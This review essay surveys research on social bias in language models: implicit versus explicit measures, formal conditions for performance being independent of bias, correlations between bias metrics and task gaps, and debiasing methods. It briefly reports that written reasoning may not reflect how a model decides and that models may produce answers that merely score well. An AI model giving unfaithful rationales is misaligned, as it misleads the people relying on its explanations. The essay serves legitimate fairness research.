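Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether biased answers follow biased reasoning. They gave BBQ questions about 11 kinds of bias to five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2.5 7B.

The correlation between biased thoughts and biased decisions was below 0.6 for every model and kind of bias. For age, nationality and socioeconomic status, it ranged from about 0.30 to 0.56. Rajwal and colleagues conclude that, unlike people, models that make biased decisions do not always have biased thoughts. The contrast with people is doubtful, since implicit measures of bias predict human behaviour only weakly.

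The measurements were also rough. Another model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether the reasoning was biased, and every wrong answer counted as biased, even if the model had misread the question. Such errors tend to lower a correlation, as unreliable tests do in studies of people. Earlier research also found that models do not consistently use the reasoning steps they write, so written reasoning is an uncertain guide to how a model reached its answer. It is probably better to treat the reasoning as another statement than as a direct view of the model's attitudes.

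### A gap in the wrong place

The case for the weaker goal requires models that act fairly despite having biased associations. Bai and colleagues mostly found models that made fair statements but had biased associations and made biased decisions. Li and colleagues found a similar split between models' direct answers and their simulated decisions. These models are more like an employer who endorses equal opportunity but rejects applicants with Black names than a person who overcomes an implicit bias.

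Such a gap can also make a model wrong about plain facts. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) rewrote BBQ questions in *ImplicitBBQ* so that a detail, such as wrinkles or praying namaz, indicated a person's group without naming it. In one example, Person A, who has wrinkles, tries to help Person B, who has smooth skin, remember an event. When asked who has trouble remembering things, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly named Person A, but it answered correctly when the text said "old man" and "more youthful man" instead. The stereotype led the model to a wrong answer even though the text had settled the question, so the model failed the independence goal here. Across the open-weight models, which anyone can download, bias on questions without enough information to answer them was more than six times as high with indirect cues as with explicit labels.

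Some results do fit the pattern the argument needs. GPT-4 strongly associated gender with school subjects but usually approved when asked about an individual woman studying science. Llama 3 paired negative words with "black" but not with typically Black names. The models that Bai and colleagues tested also refused about 20% of the decision prompts but none of the word association prompts. A model with biased associations does not always act on them, but whether it does can depend on small differences in the prompt. Direct questions about stereotypes are therefore poor evidence that a model meets the independence goal, and a developer has to test the task itself.

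### Whether models have implicit attitudes at all

All these comparisons assume that the indirect tests measure something different from the direct ones. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal, or "street language", is a way of speaking Dutch that developed in multicultural cities. It borrows words, such as "doekoe" (money), from Sranan, Moroccan heritage languages and others.

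Eighty-three Dutch speakers took an Implicit Association Test (IAT) and completed rating scales, both measuring how strongly they linked Straattaal with people from migrant backgrounds. Both measures showed a strong link, but people's scores on the two were only weakly correlated, at 0.19. Seven language models completed the same rating scales and, in place of the IAT, Bai and colleagues' word association test. The models' scores on the two measures had a correlation of 0.58, which was higher when the word test named the language varieties and ethnic groups.

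Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that both tests draw on the same learned associations in a model, and that models may have no equivalent of the human distinction between automatic and deliberate thought. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, because the human correlation compares individuals, while the model correlation compares seven models, each tested with an instruction to answer as a Straattaal speaker, with an instruction to answer as a non-speaker, and with neither. An instruction that shifts both scores together would raise the model correlation.

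They also gathered more direct evidence by giving the word association test to 40 people, who assigned Straattaal and standard Dutch words to names. In 100 of 160 completed tests, every pairing followed the stereotype. The participants had probably noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. If so, the test is an indirect way of asking for a stereotype and does not measure an automatic response, at least in people.

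On this reading, Bai and colleagues found that only some prompts trigger a model's training against bias, not that the model has a hidden attitude beneath its professed beliefs. That would weaken the psychological precedent for the weaker goal, but not the goal itself, which does not depend on whether models have attitudes.

Naming a group does not always make a model more careful. Naming the group reduced biased pairings for race in Llama 3, but naming Straattaal increased them. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which Oldenhof and colleagues cite, reports the same effect and found that the associations also affected simulated hiring decisions. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect, though neither study tests this explanation.

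### Where models differ from people

The analogy is weakest on motivation. In Fazio's MODE model, people override an automatic attitude when they have both the motivation and the opportunity. Developers can give a model more opportunity by letting it reason before it answers, but nobody has established what would count as its motivation. In an earlier version of their paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), Bai and colleagues suggested that alignment might work like the way people learn egalitarian norms. A person who sincerely accepts such a norm has a reason to apply it in unfamiliar situations, even if they sometimes fail. Hullman's account of later training gives no similar reason to expect fairness outside the range of prompts it covered.

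It is also harder to say whose attitude a test has measured. When Oldenhof and colleagues added a single sentence to the prompt telling models to answer as Straattaal speakers, all seven rated Straattaal more positively than standard Dutch, reversing the usual preference. Bai and colleagues had to put both of their tests in one prompt partly because separate runs of GPT-4 do not correspond to separate people whom they could follow from one test to the next.

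In other ways, models are easier to test than people. A tester can have a model judge the same application a thousand times with only the name changed, which an employer cannot do with a manager. Sun and colleagues could compare a model before and after alignment and then alter its internal activity to test their explanation, whereas psychologists have no equivalent way to establish what causes a person's behaviour.

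An organisation can also withhold information from a model, for example by deleting names from job applications. But the model can still respond to a cue that nobody thought to delete, as the questions about wrinkles and prayer show.

The evidence on decisions is also getting old. Bai and colleagues' main results come from models available in early 2024, with a shorter demonstration on GPT-4o, which was also the newest OpenAI model Li and colleagues tested. Oldenhof and colleagues tested more recent models and still found strong associations in Claude 4.5 Sonnet (average score 0.87) and GPT-5.1 (0.80), but not in Qwen3-30B (0.05). They did not test whether those associations affected decisions, and none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

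## What it means for performance to be independent of bias

A developer who tests a model on its actual task has to decide what counts as a pass. The requirement that "remaining bias should not affect performance" is too vague to settle this, because it could refer to single outputs, accuracy on different kinds of sentences, accuracy for different people, or what would happen if the bias changed. A model can meet one of these conditions and fail another, and most studies test only one.

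### Four ways to state the goal

Let f(x) be a model's output for input x, and let x′ be the same input with only the group changed, for example with "she" in place of "he". Let Acc be the share of correct answers.

| Condition | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | f(x) = f(x′) | The output stays the same when only the group mentioned changes |
| Stereotype | Acc(fitting cases) = Acc(defying cases) | The model is as accurate on cases that defy a stereotype as on cases that fit it |
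| User | Acc(group 1) = Acc(group 2) = … | The model is as accurate for one group of users as for another |
| Intervention | Performance(M, b) = Performance(M, b′) | Changing model M's measured bias from b to b′ leaves its performance unchanged |

*Survey on Sociodemographic Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) describes the idea behind the swap condition, which is that a decision about someone is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For language tasks, the condition should apply only when the right answer is the same for both inputs. A translator, for example, should use different pronouns after "John's sister" and "John's brother".

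The user condition is empirical fairness. Cabello and colleagues measure departures from it as the difference in performance between the best-served and worst-served groups.

The goal also depends on the definition of bias. Gupta and colleagues call a model biased if it "does not perform consistently across all demographic groups". By that definition, a biased model can't meet the user condition, so the weaker goal would be contradictory. The weaker goal makes sense only if researchers can measure bias separately from performance, for example as the link between "nurse" and "she".

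No test can establish that a model performs exactly equally well on two kinds of sentence. If its true accuracy is 85% on both, and a developer tests it on 200 of each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 7 percentage points. The developer therefore has to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, and collect enough examples to detect it.

### An example with pronouns

WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different occupations, is a common test of the stereotype condition. One sentence reads "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." The model has to identify "he" as the physician. Changing "he" to "she" leaves the answer the same, but the sentence now defies the stereotype that physicians are men. Researchers subtract a model's performance on sentences that defy stereotypes from its performance on sentences that fit them.

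Here are three invented models, each tested on 100 pairs of sentences:

| Model | Accuracy on fitting sentences | Accuracy on defying sentences | Gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 85% |
| B | 85% | 85% | 0 | 85% |
| C | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |

Models A and B have the same overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the problem with A. Like B, model C meets the stereotype condition, but only because it is 20 points worse than A at recognising a male physician. It is no better than A at recognising a female one. The goal therefore needs to include a minimum level of performance as well as equality. If the minimum were 80% on each kind of sentence, only B would pass.

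Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, require at minimum that debiasing substantially reduce the gap without lowering performance for the group that the original model served less well. A stricter version also protects the other group. Turning model A into model C would meet the basic requirement, because accuracy on the defying sentences stays at 75%, but not the stricter one.

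Zhu and colleagues found a real case that fails even the basic version. They tested four debiasing methods on a program that identifies people's professions from short biographies. One method reduced the typical gap between women and men from 15.7 percentage points to 12.0, but the share of professions the program identified correctly fell from 80.6% to 73.4% for women and from 78.7% to 71.4% for men.

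The program did better for women in some professions and for men in others. These differences largely cancel out in an overall average, which is why the overall figures differ by only 2 points even though the gap is 15.7 points. To stop them cancelling, Zhu and colleagues squared the gap in each of the 28 professions, averaged the squares and took the square root. A drop in this figure can still hide harm in some professions, since the method that lowered it to 12.0 widened the gap in 39% of them. None of the four methods met the basic version of the standard in more than half of the professions.

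### When the conditions disagree

On paired sentences like those in WinoBias, a model that meets the swap condition must also meet the stereotype condition, because it gives the same answer to both sentences in every pair. But a model can meet the stereotype condition without meeting the swap condition. Suppose model B gets both sentences right in 70 pairs, only the fitting sentence right in 15, and only the defying sentence right in the other 15. Its accuracy is 85% on both kinds of sentence, but changing the pronoun changes its answer in 30 of the 100 pairs.

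The stereotype condition concerns people whom the text mentions, while the user condition concerns people who use the system. A simple formula connects them, if we assume that accuracy depends only on the kind of sentence and not on who wrote it:

gap between two groups of users = difference in their shares of fitting sentences × gap between fitting and defying sentences

If 80% of women's sentences and 80% of men's sentences fit the stereotype, model A is 91% accurate for both groups. It meets the user condition even though it fails the stereotype condition. If only 60% of women's sentences fit, its accuracy for women drops to 87%, which is 4 points (0.2 × 20) lower than for men.

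The assumption often fails, because groups also differ in how they write. Programs that detect hate speech tend to misclassify African-American English as hateful. Such a program could meet the swap condition by rating a tweet the same whether it mentions Black or white people, but fail the user condition by censoring Black users more often because of their dialect.

A model can meet the intervention condition and still be unfair. If model A stayed at 95% and 75% no matter how much a developer changed its measured bias, something else would be causing the gap. The intervention condition is therefore useful for testing whether a bias affects performance, but is a poor standard of fairness by itself.

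"Accuracy" also conceals a choice between measures that can conflict. Zhu and colleagues imagine a hospital that searches social media biographies for surgeons to show them a job advertisement. Two common measures of such a search are recall, the share of actual surgeons that the program finds, and precision, the share of the people it selects who really are surgeons. Suppose that it finds 80% of the surgeons of each gender and wrongly selects 10% of everyone else:

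| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Surgeons | 300 | 100 |
| Surgeons the program finds | 240 | 80 |
| Other people it wrongly selects | 70 | 90 |
| Precision | 77% | 47% |

The program makes each kind of error at the same rate for women and men, but its precision is much lower for women because the base rates differ. Surgeons make up 30% of the men and only 10% of the women, so wrong selections make up a larger share of the women it picks. When base rates differ, a program that makes errors can't have equal recall, equal rates of wrong selection and equal precision at once.

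In this situation, the program could still have equal recall and precision for women and men if it wrongly selected only about 2.6% of the women who aren't surgeons, but it would then treat women and men who aren't surgeons differently. Cabello and colleagues' broader claim that any two measures of different types conflict here is therefore slightly too strong. A developer has to choose a measure according to the harm. Recall matters most if the worst outcome is that qualified women never see the advertisement. In hate speech detection, both kinds of error can be serious, since one censors harmless posts and the other lets abuse through.

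### Four groups and seven words

Cabello and colleagues argue most directly that association bias and equal performance for users are separate matters. They begin with a thought experiment about people who live in the north, east, west and south and use only seven words. Four of the words name the groups, and the other three are general words, one negative, one positive and one neutral. Nobody uses the word for their own group. Northerners complain about "eastern", easterners about "western", westerners about "southern", and southerners about "northern". Everyone uses the group word they complain about as often as each of the three general words.

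A simple program learns from this text to classify messages as negative, positive or neutral. It links all four groups with negative sentiment, so it is biased against all of them. But if each message is a single word, the program is 100% accurate for everyone, because these words are negative no matter who uses them.

Now a developer debiases "northern" by making it equally probable in negative, positive and neutral messages. Performance doesn't improve for northerners, because they never use the word. Cabello and colleagues conclude that performance gets worse for southerners, who do use the word, but don't calculate by how much.

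The loss depends on what the program does when a word gives it no information. If it picks one of the three categories at random, it will be right about a third of the southerners' messages that contain "northern". These are a quarter of their messages, so its accuracy for southerners falls to 75% + 25% ÷ 3, or about 83%. If it instead picks the most common category in the data, it will choose "negative", since half of all messages are negative. It will then be right about all the southerners' messages that contain "northern", so the harm to southerners is avoidable. Northerners gain nothing in either case.

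From this, Cabello and colleagues derive what they call the in-group affinity assumption. Debiasing the words for a group improves performance for that group only if its members use those words more often than other people do, or differently. For example, if northerners proudly called themselves "northern", a program that had learned the word mostly from southerners' complaints would misread them, and debiasing could help.

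The thought experiment shows that a model can be biased against a group and still serve it perfectly. But performance can still depend on bias. With random guessing, removing the bias opened a 17-point gap between southerners and everyone else. The association affected performance for the people who used the word, not the people it described.

Cabello and colleagues then look for evidence about how groups talk. Research on Chinese social media found that the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a writer is a young woman. Children too young for college tweet about it more than college-age adults do. Democrats on Twitter mention Donald Trump and the Republican Party more than Republicans do. Cabello and colleagues accept an exception for reclaimed slurs, such as "queer", but think these are too rare to matter in most applications.

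These examples give good reason to doubt that debiasing the words for a group will help that group. But they also show that groups use words differently, so a biased word can affect some users more than others. For example, Cabello and colleagues say that correcting how a model represents the pop stars' names would help the young women who write about them. The survey covers how groups talk about each other, not whether people act on their implicit attitudes, so it doesn't add to the human precedent for the weaker goal.

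### Bias and performance in 13 models

To see whether the two go together in practice, Cabello and colleagues measured both in 13 models from the BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA families. They used three measures of bias, all based on 60 occupations that are stereotypically male or female. One is the log probability bias score, which gives a model a sentence such as "___ is a chef" and compares the words it might put in the blank:

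score = log [p("he" with "chef") ÷ p("he" with no occupation)] − log [p("she" with "chef") ÷ p("she" with no occupation)]

The average is positive if occupations generally favour "he" and negative if they favour "she". The other two measures adapt WEAT, the association test for word embeddings, to these newer models.

For performance, they used sentences that people from different social groups had completed, such as "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to". They compared how often a model's first guess matched the words that men and women chose. They also calculated the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a model 1 point if the person's word is its first guess, half a point if it is the second, a third of a point if it is the third, and so on. These are the scores for four of the models, with gaps in percentage points:

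| Model | Log probability bias score | WEAT (Lauscher's version) | Gap in first guesses | Gap in mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roberta-base | −2.32 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| bert-large-uncased | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.34 |
| bert-base-uncased | 0.86 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| albert-xxlarge-v2 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

Cabello and colleagues point to roberta-base, which has one of the strongest biases on the log probability score but performs almost equally for men and women. By the same score, bert-large-uncased has little bias but larger performance gaps. This contrast depends on the measure. On the version of WEAT in the table, bert-large-uncased is the more biased of the two, as we would expect if bias caused unequal performance.

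Three bias measures and two performance measures make six comparisons. Cabello and colleagues published only the sign of each correlation, but their scores are enough to calculate the sizes. Five of the six correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The sixth, between the version of WEAT in the table and the gap in mean reciprocal rank, is about 0.61. That would be statistically significant if it were the only comparison, but one high value among six could easily be chance. "Uncorrelated" therefore fairly describes most of the results, but not all.

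There was also little unfairness to explain, since no gap was larger than 1.63 points. The models are small and old, the test covers only men and women, and guessing a missing word is fairly different from the tasks people use models for today. The results are best read as a warning against using a bias score to predict how fairly a model will perform.

### Other comparisons between models

Several other teams compared models' internal bias with their behaviour on tasks, though few tested whether models performed equally well for different users. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, studied 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They compared association scores with errors in detecting toxic comments and with the tone of the text the models wrote. Only a few correlations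 were positive and statistically significant.

Some of this disagreement came from comparing different biases. One association test used pleasant and unpleasant words, while the task concerned toxic language. When Cao and colleagues repeated the test with toxic and non-toxic words, its correlation with differences in the toxicity of text about men and women rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Most of the other correlations between this test and measures of toxicity also rose, but many were still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

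Task measures can be unstable too. When Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's temperature, which makes its word choices more random, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6% on a small set of prompts. The model hadn't changed, so a weak correlation may be partly due to settings like temperature.

The choice of test sentences also affects internal measures. *Choose Your Lenses* found that one strong correlation between internal bias and the task measure vanished when the researchers used different datasets for the two. The internal bias score then explained only 2.5% of the variation in the task measure. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports that internal measures often disagree with each other, depending on the sentence templates and how researchers extract a word's vector. If two measures of the same bias disagree, they can't both be good predictors of bias in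 a task.

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, added debiased models to the comparison. They trained seven models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, and versions debiased by three methods, for particular tasks. One task came close to testing the swap condition. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor rules out "The man ate a bagel" or "The woman ate a bagel", so a model should treat both alike. Internal bias was only weakly correlated with bias on the tasks. The debiased models also gradually relearned bias during the further training, both from the example texts and from the labels people had given them. A low bias score before this training is therefore a poor predictor of bias in the finished system.

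*Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied something closer to concept erasure. It tested whether a model performs more equally across groups when its internal vectors reveal less about a text's author. According to Cabello and colleagues, it found no correlation between the two. This agrees with the biography test of LEACE, in which a large gap between women and men returned after the researchers had erased linear information about gender.

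More recent models provide the strongest support for the weaker goal. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames, some of which are much more common in the wealthy districts of Santiago than elsewhere. Each model first divided 100 points between levels of school and university prestige, given only a surname. It then scored 192 invented profiles of people seeking a university place, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. Only the names in the profiles changed, so the scoring tested the swap condition.

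Gemini scored elite surnames 62 points higher than common ones for high status, but its average scores for profiles with the two kinds of surname differed by only 0.01 points. Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with high status. In five of the eight, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, a limit Abdullah X set in advance. The results for the other three models were less certain, but none showed a large advantage for elite surnames.

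This is good evidence that a model can have a strong association and hardly use it in a decision. But the profiles contained clear evidence about each person's merits, and a model might rely more on a surname when it has little else to go on. An average near zero could also hide changes in individual cases, whereas the swap condition applies to every case. One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, scored profiles 2.7 to 5.8 points lower when they included a surname, elite or not.

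The results also show why a model needs a minimum level of performance as well as equal treatment. DeepSeek V3.2 was almost unaffected by the surnames, but its scores were on average 58 points away from the correct ones. It ranked the profiles well, so most of the error came from using the wrong scale. An organisation that used these scores to accept everyone above a fixed threshold could still have made bad decisions.

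### Why a comparison between models is not enough

Across the eight models, Abdullah X found a correlation of 0.20 between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions. With so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Even a precisely estimated correlation of zero would not show that bias has no effect within a model.

Consider three invented models in which each unit of measured bias adds 5 points to the gap between fitting and defying sentences. Other causes, such as the choice of training text, also contribute:

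| Model | Measured bias | Gap from bias | Gap from other causes | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 5 points | 15 points | 20 points |
| E | 2 | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| F | 3 | 15 points | 5 points | 20 points |

Removing the bias from model F would cut its gap from 20 points to 5. Someone comparing the three models might still conclude that bias doesn't matter, because bias triples across them while the total gap stays the same. A comparison could also make bias seem to matter when it doesn't, because models with more bias may perform less equally for some unrelated reason, such as a smaller training set.

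A better test is to change the bias in one model and see whether its performance changes, as in the intervention condition. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) did something close to this with word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made some embeddings less biased and others more biased, by removing some sentences from the training text or by moving words closer together or further apart after training. They then trained programs to resolve pronouns in English and to detect hate speech in English and Spanish.

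Their results followed no consistent pattern. For pronouns, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with the performance gap when they used word2vec embeddings, but no correlation when they used fastText embeddings. For English hate speech, WEAT's correlation with the gap in recall was positive when they adjusted the finished embeddings and negative when they changed the training text. They advised researchers to test applications directly instead of relying on WEAT to measure progress.

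However, their WEAT word lists covered careers and family, or school subjects such as mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias covers particular jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that this mismatch had hidden a real link. They produced 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and measured WEAT with the same jobs and pronouns that appear in WinoBias. The correlation with the gap between sentences that fit stereotypes and sentences that defy them was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the original word lists.

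When Katô and Miyao changed how closely an embedding linked jobs to "he" and "she", the program's errors changed too. This is strong evidence against independence on this task, and it fits the earlier finding that editing stereotypes in Llama 3 8B roughly halved a similar gap. But the bias they measured was not the only cause, since a gap of about 10 points remained on a score that combines precision and recall even when WEAT was zero.

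In hate speech detection, by contrast, the correlations ranged only from −0.23 to 0.33, even with matched word lists. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because WEAT tests words in isolation, whereas a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful. They add that a combined score could hide an effect. If a program links a group with hateful words, it should catch more of the hateful tweets associated with that group but also flag more of the harmless ones. Recall would rise and precision would fall, leaving the combined score almost unchanged. But their separate figures for precision and recall didn't clearly follow this pattern, so the reason for the weak correlations remains uncertain.

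A test of the intervention condition must also include enough cases in which the bias could matter. If only 2% of the sentences in a test contain female, male or stereotypical words, a drop of 20 points on those sentences lowers the overall score by 0.4 points. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (2023) compared test sets that contained such words and found that researchers consistently underestimate the effect of debiasing. Meade and colleagues found that debiasing had little effect on average scores for language understanding, but this may not mean that performance hardly depends on bias. A developer who wants to know whether the link between "nurse" and "she" affects a system has to test the system on sentences about nurses, including male nurses.

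## Ways of keeping bias out of a model's decisions

Developers can try to keep a bias from affecting a task without removing it from the model. They can change the text the model receives, tell it to avoid bias, have it reason before answering, train it to catch stereotypes, or correct its output. Each approach has worked in some tests, but several stopped working when researchers made the tests more realistic.

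### Hiding a person's group

One method is to delete names, pronouns and other signs of group membership from the text before the model receives it, which is the closest equivalent of an orchestra auditioning musicians behind a screen. It is hard to delete enough while keeping the document useful, because weak clues add up. Suppose half of a company's applicants are women, and a résumé contains three details that are each twice as common among women as among men. If the details occur independently within each sex, the odds that the applicant is a woman are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. One detail alone would make the odds only 2 to 1. Deleting all such details might leave little to judge.

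A single detail that suggests a candidate's race can be enough to bias a model's decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymised résumés about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or predominantly white (Georgetown or Emory). Both pairs are in the same two cities and have broadly similar standing. The models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges.

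The models were probably using the college as a clue to race, not just to prestige or region. The gap shrank considerably when Karvonen and Marks neutralised race in the models' internal activity, using a method they had calibrated on unrelated texts. An employer could delete the college too, but it is also a legitimate part of a résumé.

*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 18 models showed demographic bias when they assessed anonymised résumés that still contained subtle sociocultural markers.

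A developer can have the model rewrite a question to avoid prompting a biased answer, instead of deleting a fixed list of words. Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BiasFreeBench*, with the model answering the rewritten question in a separate session. They used questions from BBQ that lack the information needed for an answer, such as whether a jogger or a wheelchair user is more productive. The share of GPT-4o mini's answers that avoided the stereotype rose from 46.9% to 92.2%.

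In five-turn conversations, the same method raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 66.3% to 71.7% and lowered a small DeepSeek model's score from 77.8% to 74.7%. Long texts are harder to rewrite without changing their meaning, and 3.8% of the responses no longer matched the original question. A model rewriting a résumé could similarly lose or change a qualification while removing clues about the applicant.

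### Telling a model to avoid bias

The simplest method is to leave the original text unchanged and add an instruction. Ganguli and colleagues helped establish this approach in 2023 with *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. One version of their method adds an instruction against bias to the prompt, and another also has the model reason step by step (Lim, Kim and Whang, *DeFrame*, 2026). According to Karvonen and Marks, two other teams found in 2023 that simple instructions could greatly reduce race and gender bias in controlled tests of decisions such as hiring.

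Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of instruction with methods that retrain the model. These are some of their results for the BBQ questions, as the percentage of answers that avoided the stereotype:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 52.4 | 81.2 | 44.3 |
| Warning about a type of bias | 52.6 | 91.6 | 46.7 |
| Checking and revising the first answer | 82.7 | 90.8 | 58.4 |
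| Rewriting the question | 95.5 | 92.1 | 80.7 |
| Reasoning step by step to avoid bias | 82.8 | 92.6 | 87.2 |
| Training to prefer unstereotyped answers | 58.6 | 85.9 | 43.4 |
| Subtracting a "bias vector" from the parameters | 82.8 | 90.0 | 64.6 |

On average, the instructions worked better than the training methods. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models, the instructions worked better as the models got larger. But the same instruction can have very different effects on different tasks. A warning about bias hardly changed Llama's answers to the BBQ questions, but raised its score in the longer conversations from 76.8% to 89.2%.

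The last method in the table trains a copy of the model to give biased answers, then subtracts the resulting change from the original model's parameters. It improved the bias scores but damaged the models. Llama's accuracy on a test of choosing the more plausible cause or effect fell from 94% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%, so any reasonable minimum for performance would rule this method out.

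The scoring also makes these results look closer to the independence goal than they are. Each question describes two people and gives no evidence for choosing between them, but the score counts an answer as free of bias if it names the person who contradicts the stereotype. A model that chose at random would score 50%, while one that always chose against the stereotype would score 100%, even though its choices would depend entirely on group.

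### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning before it answers might give a model the opportunity to correct a biased association. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with Bai and colleagues' word association test. They used 15 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and ran each test 50 times with and without reasoning. A score of 1 means that every pairing follows the stereotype, and 0 means no pattern:

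| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude (Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama (3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude but made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is more convincing than the GPT result because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For GPT, they had to compare two different models, which may also differ in other ways.

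The effect also varied by stereotype. It was largest for the link between race and guilt and close to zero for skin tone, perhaps because words like "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model is less careful when it interprets "black" as a colour.

A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. Some neutral words tend to appear alongside pleasant or unpleasant ones. People write about causing damage and restoring peace, for example, so "cause" has unpleasant associations and "restore" has pleasant ones. Reasoning did not significantly change the strength of these associations in any of the models. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that developers emphasised in training, which cover stereotypes but not the associations of words like "cause". If so, reasoning may not help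 with a bias that developers never addressed.

These were tests of word pairing, and Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the connection with real decisions still needs research. The evidence on decisions is mixed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that asking models for a rationale tended to increase bias in hiring, but step-by-step reasoning was the best method in most of Xu and colleagues' tests. Xu and colleagues told the model to think about how to avoid bias, whereas asking for a rationale may only lead a model to justify the choice it was going to make anyway.

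### Teaching a model a procedure

*Debias It Yourself* goes further by giving a model specific steps for dealing with a stereotype. The steps come from a programme that Devine and colleagues published in 2012 to help people break habits of prejudice, which combines five techniques:

- **Stereotype replacement:** recognise a stereotype, consider why it may be wrong, and replace it with a fairer interpretation.
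- **Counter-stereotypical imaging:** imagine a person who contradicts the stereotype, in detail.
- **Individuation:** look for information about the individual and adjust the first judgement.
- **Perspective taking:** consider the situation from the point of view of the person stereotyped.
- **Positive contact:** recall a good interaction with a member of the group and use it to question the stereotype.

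A model using counter-stereotypical imaging might respond to the claim that women are too emotional to lead by describing how Jacinda Ardern led New Zealand through major crises. For positive contact, a model has to invent an interaction because it has no past ones to recall.

The researchers applied these techniques in three ways. SHOW puts the technique in the prompt, with or without a worked example. TRAIN adjusts the model's parameters using 500 examples of biased statements and corrected responses. REVISE has the model answer normally, then apply a technique to its own answer. The researchers tested these methods and some combinations of them on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B with five bias benchmarks, and compared them with 11 earlier debiasing methods.

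REVISE alone and REVISE combined with TRAIN had the two best average ranks for every model. TRAIN alone helped only modestly and inconsistently. Some earlier methods reduced bias about as much as REVISE but made the models much worse at reasoning questions, perhaps by teaching them to give vague answers or refuse. REVISE and TRAIN largely avoided this decline.

The techniques also transferred to some extent. After training on examples about gender alone, Llama 3.1 8B showed up to 14.8% less bias on other dimensions. This is the best result, not the average, and the paper's introduction gives it in percentage points, which would be a larger effect when the original bias was small. Xu and colleagues also found transfer with a different method. Training a model to prefer unstereotyped answers about gender worked about as well as training it on all the types of bias they had.

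It is less clear that the psychology matters, since all five techniques reduced bias by similar amounts. Much of the benefit may come from having the model check its answer at all. A simpler method, having the model revise its own answers, did worse on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models process social information differently or have just become better at producing answers that score well. They didn't test dialogue or agentic tasks.

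Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, looked for the parts of language models that help them avoid biased answers. They compared cases in which a model gave a biased answer with cases in which it did not, and identified the units whose activity best separated the two. These units contain less than 2% of the model's parameters. Switching them off reduced Mistral 7B's accuracy on BBQ questions that give too little information to answer from 70.9% to 4.7%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen units reduced it only to 63.0%.

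The result fits the idea behind the weaker goal, in which a model retains a bias but something else keeps that bias from affecting the answer. But the correct answer to each of these questions was "can't answer", so switching off the units may instead have removed the model's ability to choose that option, whether or not a stereotype was involved. Zhang and colleagues also found that training only these units made models fairer in several other tests while preserving their general abilities.

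### Controlling the output

Deery and Bailey prefer to correct a system's output because they think a model that accurately represents how people use words is useful even when that usage is sexist, just as a recording of an employer's racist remarks is useful evidence. A camera that blurred out wrongdoing could not help identify a thief.

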